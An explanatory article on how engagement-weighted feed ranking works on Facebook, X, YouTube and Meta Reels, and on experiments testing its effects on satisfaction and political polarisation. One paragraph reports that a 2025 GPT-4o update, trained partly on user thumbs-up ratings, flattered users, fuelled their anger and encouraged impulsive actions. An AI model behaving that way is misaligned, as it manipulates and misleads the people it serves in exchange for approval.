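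Each of them was right about part of the formula. A paywall does make people less likely to like or share a link, and a model that predicts this is simply accurate. But the August code gave a click on a link to another site a weight of 0.2 and a reply a weight of 5, a ratio that X chose and that no fact about readers required.

### Facebook's weights after 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. People had been commenting and posting less. He said the change would probably reduce the time users spent on Facebook, so it was not simply an attempt to maximise time spent.

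Facebook's weights became public in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were. A long comment takes more effort than a like and often shows real interest between friends, but a long comment written in anger earned the same 30 points.

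Facebook's researchers soon found that publishers and political parties were changing what they posted. In a 2019 report, two of them wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80% because of the new ranking. The party had reason to blame Facebook for its tone, which may have affected the estimate. But the team could work out what the weights rewarded without seeing them, by watching which of its posts spread.

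Facebook also used the total of these points as a product metric, which made the problem harder to catch. A change that brought more angry comments would raise both the ranking score and the metric, so it would pass an A/B test judged on that metric.

*How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises a later Washington Post analysis of how the weights changed over several years. From 2017, each emoji reaction, including the angry face, counted as much as five likes. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. The company lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and disturbing content but used Facebook as much as before.

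Facebook was less willing to change its ranking where it expected to lose interactions. In 2020 staff removed a term from the ranking of civic and health posts that had favoured those likely to set off later comments and reshares. According to an internal memo published by The Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend this change to other subjects if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. Engineers could propose changes to the weights, but the chief executive had the final say on how large a loss was acceptable.

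Meta now says the goal of Facebook's feed is to show people posts they "find valuable". Readers can't tell from this how much weight the ranking gives a comment relative to a like.

### From Twitter's weights to X's

When Twitter published its code in March 2023, the main files contained only placeholders for the weights, all set to zero. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the real weights in a readme file, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. The file was in a separate collection of code for training models, as *Engagement Weight Calculator* explains.

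In 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1, the same as in August 2026. Social Media Today lists a weight of 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. A reply was worth 27 likes in 2023, compared with 10 in August 2026. The comparison is rough because a different model now makes the predictions, and its probabilities may be generally higher or lower.

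People who wanted a larger audience used the published weights to decide how to post. The obvious advice was to answer everyone who replied to you. In 2023, thezvi tried this and found that it helped small accounts but that its effect was drowned out at large scale. Users were still sharing the 2023 weights as current in January 2026. When X published new weights that August, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) discussed what they meant for people trying to "work within the system".

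Posts can also earn replies by making people angry. The most widely read posts by thezvi had always been at least slightly toxic, leaving readers room to object. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier eventually confirmed that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts written to provoke anger) in people's feeds, and that the company had known angry replies led people to see more ragebait.

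To remedy this, X raised the reply weight for friends in July 2026. In the For You formula, the higher weight applies to original posts by people who follow the user and whom the user follows back, although Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported it as a boost for friends' replies. Bier called the change a "15x boost", but the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which quadruples it to 20.

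The change can lift friends' posts above a stranger's provocative post, whose score stays the same. If the kitchen photo comes from a mutual follow, its score rises from 0.069 to 0.144, above the 0.116 of the stranger's opinion about cyclists. A friend's post that nobody is likely to answer gains almost nothing.

Bier said the change had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no supporting figures. By thezvi's count, posts from followed accounts rose from 27% of one For You feed in April to 37% of its first 300 posts after the July change. The count covers only one user's feed, and X had made other changes in between. Some users who followed thousands of accounts complained that they now saw hardly any posts from anyone else.

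X has also started to ignore some weights for particular posts. Its spam software labels posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks. X describes the effect of the reply label as "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post". With that label, Post B's score would drop from 0.155 to 0.005. Mick, who found the labels, couldn't confirm that they already affect the ranking, because one of the switches isn't in the public code.

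*Engagement Weight Calculator* points out that X could also use different weights for different users or regions. The weights are outside the model, so X would not have to retrain it.

### Surveys and quality ratings

A company can also put survey answers into the formula. YouTube does this, according to a 2021 blog post by Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering there. It asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never fill in a survey, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it receives to predict everyone else's. It keeps some answers out of the training to check that the predictions are right.

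The predicted answer then becomes one more *p* in the formula, with its own weight. Suppose the user has a 60% chance of calling the kitchen photo worth their time and a 30% chance of saying so about the cyclists (invented figures again). If that answer has a weight of 0.5, the photo ranks first, by 0.369 to 0.305. If the weight is 0.2, the cyclists rank first, by 0.215 to 0.189, though a company can truthfully say that it uses surveys in both cases.

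People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and a model that learns from few answers will often rely on the same behaviour the survey was meant to correct for. If people who finish a video usually give it five stars, the model will tend to predict five stars for anything people finish, including the illness videos.

Other signals don't depend on the individual user's opinion. Facebook gave news publishers a quality score, which normally played a small part in ranking. Roose and colleagues reported that Facebook temporarily gave the score more weight days after the US election of November 2020, and large news organisations such as CNN and NPR became more prominent. Facebook could make the change quickly because the score already existed.

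Another signal is approval from people who usually disagree with each other. A post that both sides like is more likely to be accurate or well made than one that only one side likes, which may simply flatter that side. Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that such approval works as a measure of quality.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded that adding quality signals and surveys about individual items to an engagement-based ranking can keep more people on a platform. Their evidence came partly from company staff and partly from published experiments, and companies are more likely to talk about changes that worked. Still, the finding gives even a company that cares only about growth a reason to use these signals.

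The gain can take a long time to appear, as it did when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. Facebook found the same with notifications, which it also selects by predicting what people will respond to. In a long experiment, it sent some users only the notifications it expected to matter most. These users visited less at first, so the change would have looked like a failure in a test of ordinary length. Over about a year the loss disappeared, and they ended up using the app more.

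## Does a feed tuned for engagement show people what they want?

Companies have good reasons to rank by what people do instead of what they say. Everyone who opens an app produces engagement data, but few people fill in surveys, and the models used to predict the missing answers are often weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real survey answers, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Complaints are also scarce, and Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

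Engagement is also fairly hard to fake in bulk, because watching an hour of documentaries takes much longer than ticking a box to say you love them. But people can still exploit real responses. In 2019 Facebook found that foreigners, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. They mainly reposted material that had already drawn a lot of engagement.

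The best argument for treating engagement as a sign of what people want is that they could have spent the time elsewhere. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a nearly chronological feed for three months in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter kept some users on a time-ordered feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. People's extra use of the ranked feeds is some evidence that they preferred them.

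But companies have also found that what people engage with can differ from what they say they like. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which viewers rated how well a video matched their interests. When the company's older rules of thumb classed a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%.

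### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how engagement can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest would rather the host moved it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

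In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing how the impulsive self tends to behave. The result depends on four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
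- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. The paper calls this moreishness.

A session begins with a phase in which the reflective self wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the user gains *v* − *W* from each. After that the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. The user gets nothing from these and loses *W* on each, because the time could have gone to something else. Adding the two phases gives

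benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *p* rises and nothing else changes, sessions get longer and the user benefits less. Suppose that *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9 (invented figures). The reflective self then wants 10 items and gains 0.5 from each. The company, which sees only session length, keeps choosing more moreish items:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items wanted | Unwanted items | Session length | Benefit |
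|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a session would leave the user worse off than not opening the app, so the user stops opening it, which the paper calls going "cold turkey". The company sees only that sessions grew steadily and then the user quit. Sessions are longest just before the user quits, at 15 items, when the benefit has fallen to zero. A company that maximised session length would therefore leave this user no better off than someone without the app.

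Longer sessions can also mean that users benefit more. If the company found videos that held the reflective self's interest for longer, so that *q* rose to about 0.93 while *p* stayed at 0, sessions would also grow from 10 items to 14, but the benefit would rise from 5 to 7. The company couldn't tell from session length whether the benefit had risen to 7 or fallen to 1.

Moreish items may also be more valuable. If *v* were 1.5 + *p*, the benefit would peak at nearly 10, with sessions of about 12 items, and fall to zero at about 24 items. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. A company can't assume either condition holds for a feed that mixes lectures with celebrity gossip.

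One way to find out is to ask people how they feel after sessions of different lengths, and another is to count users as well as minutes. Suppose a second person has something better to do, so that *W* is 1.2. At a moreishness of 0, both people view 10 items. At 0.75, the first person views 13 items, but the second would be worse off opening the app and stays away. The average session among remaining users rises from 10 items to 13, while total viewing falls from 20 to 13.

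The model assumes that the reflective self's wishes are what the person really wants. One could object that people who plan to watch lectures and then enjoy two hours of comedy have learned something about their own tastes. The model shows that engagement could mislead a company about what users want, but measuring how often this happens requires asking real users about their feeds.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

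Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through an online survey site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, reporting what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

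The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the time-ordered ones, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking also favoured tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 for each). Readers felt somewhat worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets, though we can't tell from this whether the change lasted.

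Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more, even though ranking gets them to spend much more time on Twitter. For political tweets, they preferred the ones they would have seen without ranking. This is hard to explain if engagement simply reflects what people want. It fits the two-selves model better, although the study didn't test whether impulse was the cause.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want more, and kept the ten with the most points. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranking, and it made readers happier.

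However, almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference could therefore give people a calmer feed that contains more of what they already agree with. The researchers contrast this with earlier work on Facebook, in which ranking by engagement favoured posts from people of the user's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced that bias. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered choice. If so, giving more weight to people's considered preferences won't make their feeds more balanced.

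A small change to the third feed avoided much of the problem. Many tweets had the same number of points, and the researchers had broken these ties at random. When they instead ranked the less hostile of the tied tweets higher, attacks on political opponents became much rarer and readers did not see more from their own side. This added a goal that the researchers chose, but only where users had expressed no preference between tweets.

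The third feed was chosen from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so it is a rough guide to what a platform could do with millions. Those tweets may have included few polite ones from the other political side. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats (56%, against 43% in a national election survey).

### Users' values and what X promotes

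People can usually say what matters to them in life, even though they may not know whether they want to see a particular post. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore compared people's feeds with their values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American users of X, chosen to match the country in ethnicity, gender and party. The survey used a standard list from psychology of 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and security. A browser extension collected each person's For You and Following feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

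The researchers then looked at which posts X was more likely to put in the For You feed. They included only posts from accounts the users followed, so their results reflect X's choices among those accounts. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well (0.302), with no difference between the parties. The posts that the ranking promoted went slightly against people's values (−0.150). The ranking tended to favour posts about obeying rules, security and tradition over posts about caring for others, being dependable or protecting nature. The next table shows the differences between parties and the values in the posts that people responded to.

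| Match with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranking promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

These correlations are weak, and the figures for promoted posts describe only what the ranking changed. The posts it could choose from already matched people's values, so the For You feed may still have matched them, though less well than the Following feed. When the researchers repeated the study, they found about the same mismatch for Democrats (−0.199) and a very slight match for Republicans (0.037). The gap between the parties therefore seems reliable, while the result for Republicans was close to zero both times.

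Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts they objected to. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, yet Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. If all the other engagement had been likes, replies would have carried about two-thirds of the total weight. A Democrat who argues with posts they dislike may therefore cause the system to show them more of those posts, which leads to more arguments. Republicans may be less exposed to this loop because the most popular posts on X were closer to their values to begin with.

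The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers had usable records of only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the figures for replies are based on about 65 replies. The study also didn't change anyone's feed to see what would happen. Epstein told 404 Media that the party gap could come from the amount of right-wing content on X or from differences in how often people argue, and that more research was needed.

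In the study, likes and reposts made up more than 90% of engagement, and they mostly went to posts that matched people's values. If the researchers are right, the problem is that X gave so much weight to the exception. Stanford's own article about the study, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, goes further than the data in saying that people respond more readily to posts they object to than to posts they find agreeable. The data predate X's new ranking system and the extra weight it now gives to replies between friends.

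### Are survey answers more reliable?

All this evidence assumes that people's answers are better evidence of what they want than their behaviour is. People often give answers that make them look good, and someone who never reads foreign news may well say they want more of it. Platforms know this. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from a question about whether it would make *people* angry. Answers also bunch at the top of five-point scales, which is why one YouTube survey ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three positive options in between.

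A company can also choose the survey question that gets the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Surveys can thus make a decision the company has already made look like its users' choice.

People in the Twitter study don't seem to have answered mainly to look good. Someone trying to appear open-minded would have asked for more tweets from the other side, but participants asked for fewer. Meta also tested its survey model on more than 10 million users of Reels and similar video feeds, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. If the survey answers had been mostly insincere, ranking by them should have made people watch and respond less.

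*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind, and they enjoyed it more. But they felt that their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Users would therefore have favoured a different system depending on whether they were asked about enjoyment or about time well spent. Both answers are stated preferences, so a company that says it listens to users still has to decide which to follow.

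OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot, and the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw it three days later. One cause was that OpenAI had started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal. The company wrote that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but good ratings from users persuaded OpenAI to release it, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports. These users had deliberately pressed a button to show approval, so explicit feedback given on the spot can fail in the same way as engagement. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed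 the failure on too much focus on short-term feedback.

### Might people want to be challenged?

People may want to see posts that conflict with their values. They may follow politicians they oppose to know what those politicians are saying, and an angry reply can be a considered one. The X study can't rule this out, because it compared posts with people's values without measuring whether they wanted to see the posts. In the Twitter study, participants in 2023 said they wanted the political tweets chosen by the ranking less than the time-ordered ones. Their answers conflict with the idea that they secretly valued the provocation.

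But asking about one post at a time could miss a wish for variety, since someone might reject each opposing post and still not want a feed without any. Epstein told 404 Media that many people probably do care about seeing a diverse range of content, though he said he had no data on this. He also called the prospect of feeds that only match people's values "very scary and dark".

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) let people set the weight of each value in their feed. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds matched people's own values and differed substantially from engagement-driven feeds. This shows that people can express such preferences when they have the tools, but not that they would still be happy with those feeds after a few months.

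### Does retention correct for regret?

Judging a ranking by retention as well as engagement gives users only weak protection against regret. Platforms can argue that people who regret the time they spend will eventually stop coming back, so a company that tracks retention should notice. But in the two-selves model, the user quits only once the benefit falls below zero. In the example, the company could lengthen sessions from 10 items to 14 and cut the benefit from 5 to 1, and the user would keep opening the app.

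Even this protection depends on people knowing how a session is likely to go, as they always do in the model. In the X study, both Democrats and Republicans thought the ranking fitted their values better than it did, and people are unlikely to leave over a problem they haven't noticed. Habit may also keep them coming back.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta tested how closely regret and retention are linked. They collected survey answers about videos in 18 countries and tried to predict who would return the next day. A model using behaviour and background data was right 78% of the time. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" made no difference, but adding answers to a question about how likely people were to return for similar posts raised the figure to 83%. A company that picks its survey question by how well it predicts retention will therefore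 ask whether people will come back, and may never learn whether they thought their time was well spent.

One video may be too small a part of someone's day to affect whether they return. Bakhshi and colleagues also found that people's answers about whether a video matched their interests didn't improve the predictions, yet Meta reports that retention rose when it used such answers to rank videos. Effects too small to detect in one person's behaviour the next day can add up across many videos and people.

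The effects of a ranking change can also take years to appear. Facebook once removed some quality terms, mainly those that demoted clickbait and pages full of ads, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but Cunningham and colleagues report that after two years they were less active. The problem eventually showed up in retention, but a company that ran the usual test of a week or two would have concluded that people wanted the clickbait.

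## What changes in people when the ranking changes?

Companies' experiments on their feeds mostly measure how much people use an app. To find out whether a ranking also changes what people think and feel, researchers have to assign feeds at random and survey everyone afterwards, because people who choose a time-ordered feed differ from those who keep the default. Most of this research is American and concerns politics. It often measures affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel about their own party's supporters than about the other party's. The usual tool is a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

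### Time order on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues studied about 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 consenting Instagram users. The team included researchers from Meta, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking.

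The participants were already heavy users. Time order reduced their use, but those who had it still spent 37% more time each day than the average American user, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). They also moved some of their time to competitors. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that their time on TikTok rose by 36% and on YouTube by 20%, or about two and six hours respectively over the whole study.

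On Facebook, time order made some kinds of unwelcome post more common and others rarer:

| Kind of post | Average share of the feed | Change under time order | Change per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | +2.1 |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | +1.8 |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | −1.4 |

People also saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics (48.1% of the feed instead of 53.7%), slightly fewer from the other side, and more from sources in between.

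The surveys showed no significant change in affective polarisation, how far apart people stood on issues, what they knew about politics or whether they voted. The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they didn't know why. Three months may be too short, people get information from many other places, and these platforms had already been around for years. The last column of the table suggests another reason, since the 69% increase amounted to fewer than two extra posts in every hundred.

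Other experiments in the same project had similar results. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users and found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Allcott and colleagues removed political ads for six weeks and found no effect either (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2025). When the project's researchers removed all reshared posts from some Facebook feeds, polarisation stayed the same but people knew less about the news, because reshares had brought them more trustworthy news than untrustworthy news.

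### The emergency measures of 2020

Meta changed the comparison ranking while the experiment was running. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points to 63 temporary "break-glass" changes that the company introduced around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

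The study reported that the ranked Facebook feed contained 40.9% less material from untrustworthy sources than the time-ordered one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. A rough calculation shows the possible effect of this drop. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the time-ordered feed, the ranked feed had 59. Without a 24% drop, it would have had about 78 (59 divided by 0.76), so ranking would still have reduced such posts, but by 22% instead of 41%. The figure of 78 is only a guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the drop covered only part of the experiment.

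The results on attitudes have the same weakness. If the emergency measures also made the usual feed less inflammatory, the researchers compared a chronological feed with an unusually mild ranking and could have missed harm done by the ordinary one. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that their results might have differed if they had tested "a different content ranking system" against Facebook's, but that caveat is about other treatments they could have tried, not a change in the ranking they used as the comparison.

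The dispute matters partly because Meta has cited the research as evidence that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume (Tech Policy Press, *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*). In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta stressed that it had not paid the outside researchers and that they had full independence. It could reject their designs only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it could not censor results. But Michael Wagner, the professor who observed and reported on the collaboration, concluded that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", as Iyer notes. Wagner also called the studies rigorous and transparent.

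### Switching X's ranking on and off

Nearly everyone in the Facebook experiment had been using a ranked feed for years, so it could only show the effects of turning ranking off. On X, researchers could also test the effects of turning it on, because in 2023 about a quarter of active users had chosen the time-ordered Following feed.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited American X users through the survey company YouGov that summer and paid them to use one feed or the other, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using time order and 3,759 the ranked feed. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time. The table shows the results by where people started:

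| | Time order throughout | Time order to ranking | Ranking throughout | Ranking to time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Don't view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

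Turning the ranking on moved people towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This effect is small. If the answers follow a bell curve and you picked one person at random from each of the first two groups, the one who had switched to the ranking would be the more conservative about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Party allegiance and affective polarisation did not change.

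Turning the ranking off had no detectable effect on the index. The estimate was 0.017 towards the conservative side, and this comparison, the larger one, was precise enough to detect a reversal of 0.12.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people began to follow while they had the ranked feed. Compared with time order, the ranking cut posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3% of the feed and raised posts from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%. Some people who saw posts from conservative activists this way began to follow them. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's time-ordered feeds was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched to the ranking than for those who had not. People who switched from the ranking to time order did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

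Turning off ranking therefore removes less of its effect than it appears to. Suppose someone uses the ranked feed for two months, follows three activists they found there, and then goes back to time order. The three activists are still in the feed, and if they post often they will take up a good deal of it. To undo the effect, the user would have to go through the accounts they follow and remember how they found each one. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect. Their participants had been following accounts under Facebook's ranking for years, and kept them when the ranking stopped.

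Studies of people who stop using a platform altogether fit this explanation, because leaving also stops them seeing the accounts they follow there. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation. In a second experiment, during the 2020 election, deactivation lowered support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for statistical significance.

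The evidence for this explanation is still indirect, since nobody in the X experiment had the ranking switched on and then off again. The people who started with time order had also chosen it themselves. They were older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news. The results held after adjusting for such differences, but people who seek out a time-ordered feed may also differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as how they react to unfamiliar posts. The table gives the researchers' explanation some support, because after seven weeks people who had switched to the ranking gave about the same answers on Trump and Zelensky as people who had been using it all along.

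The direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023, some months after Elon Musk bought it and about a year before he endorsed Trump. X has since replaced its ranking system, and a different system could shift opinion in another direction or not at all.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching a feed between ranking and time order changes many things about it at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one, exposure to hostile political posts, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). They used a browser extension that intercepted each participant's For You feed on X before it appeared on the screen. A language model checked every political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and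 opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and these made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

The experiment took place in July and August 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained some politics. For three days the extension only recorded what they saw. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Each treatment had its own control group. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree thermometer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The effects were similar for both parties.

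The researchers compare this two-degree change to about three years of the average rise in polarisation in the United States, which makes it sound large. The change appeared after only a week, but they surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so it may have faded soon afterwards. The effects on anger and sadness did fade. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100, but surveys after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

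Time on X, likes and reposts didn't change significantly either. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a drop of less than one per cent, which a platform with hundreds of millions of users would notice.

### Bridging posts and added news

Jonathan Stray and colleagues then ran a longer experiment on more platforms. They held a competition for new ranking designs, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, judged by a panel of academics. They tested three of the entries and two designs of their own. MySky, the feed with adjustable sliders, grew out of this work, according to DiResta and Kramer. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. A browser extension altered their feeds between September 2024 and February 2025.

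Several of the designs use bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people on opposing sides are likely to value. The Diverse Approval ranker did this most directly. It used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would each find a political post. A post needed at least 3 for both, and its score was the lower of the two ratings. A post rated 5 and 2 would fail, while one rated 3 and 4 would pass with a score of 3. The team did not systematically check these ratings against those of real Democrats and Republicans.

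Two other rankers looked for qualities in the text itself, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, using software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. One simply sorted posts by their average on these bridging qualities. The other subtracted points for undesirable ones:

score = bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity

The negative terms include moral outrage, insults and attacks on people's identity. In an invented example, a thoughtful post scores 0.6 for bridging and 0.2 on each negative term, while a heartfelt but furious post scores 0.7 for bridging but 0.6 and 0.4 on the negative terms. The simpler ranker puts the furious post first. The formula gives the thoughtful post 0.4 and the furious one 0.2, so the thoughtful post ranks first.

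| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Sorted posts and comments by bridging qualities | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, with points off for outrage and insults | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones both parties should value | Not significant |
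| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation. On average, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of this narrowing came from people cooling towards their own party, so it is less comparable than it looks to the 2.1 degrees reported by Piccardi and colleagues, which measures only warmth towards opponents. The experiment was too small to show that any one ranker worked better than another, so chance may explain why only two in the table had significant effects.

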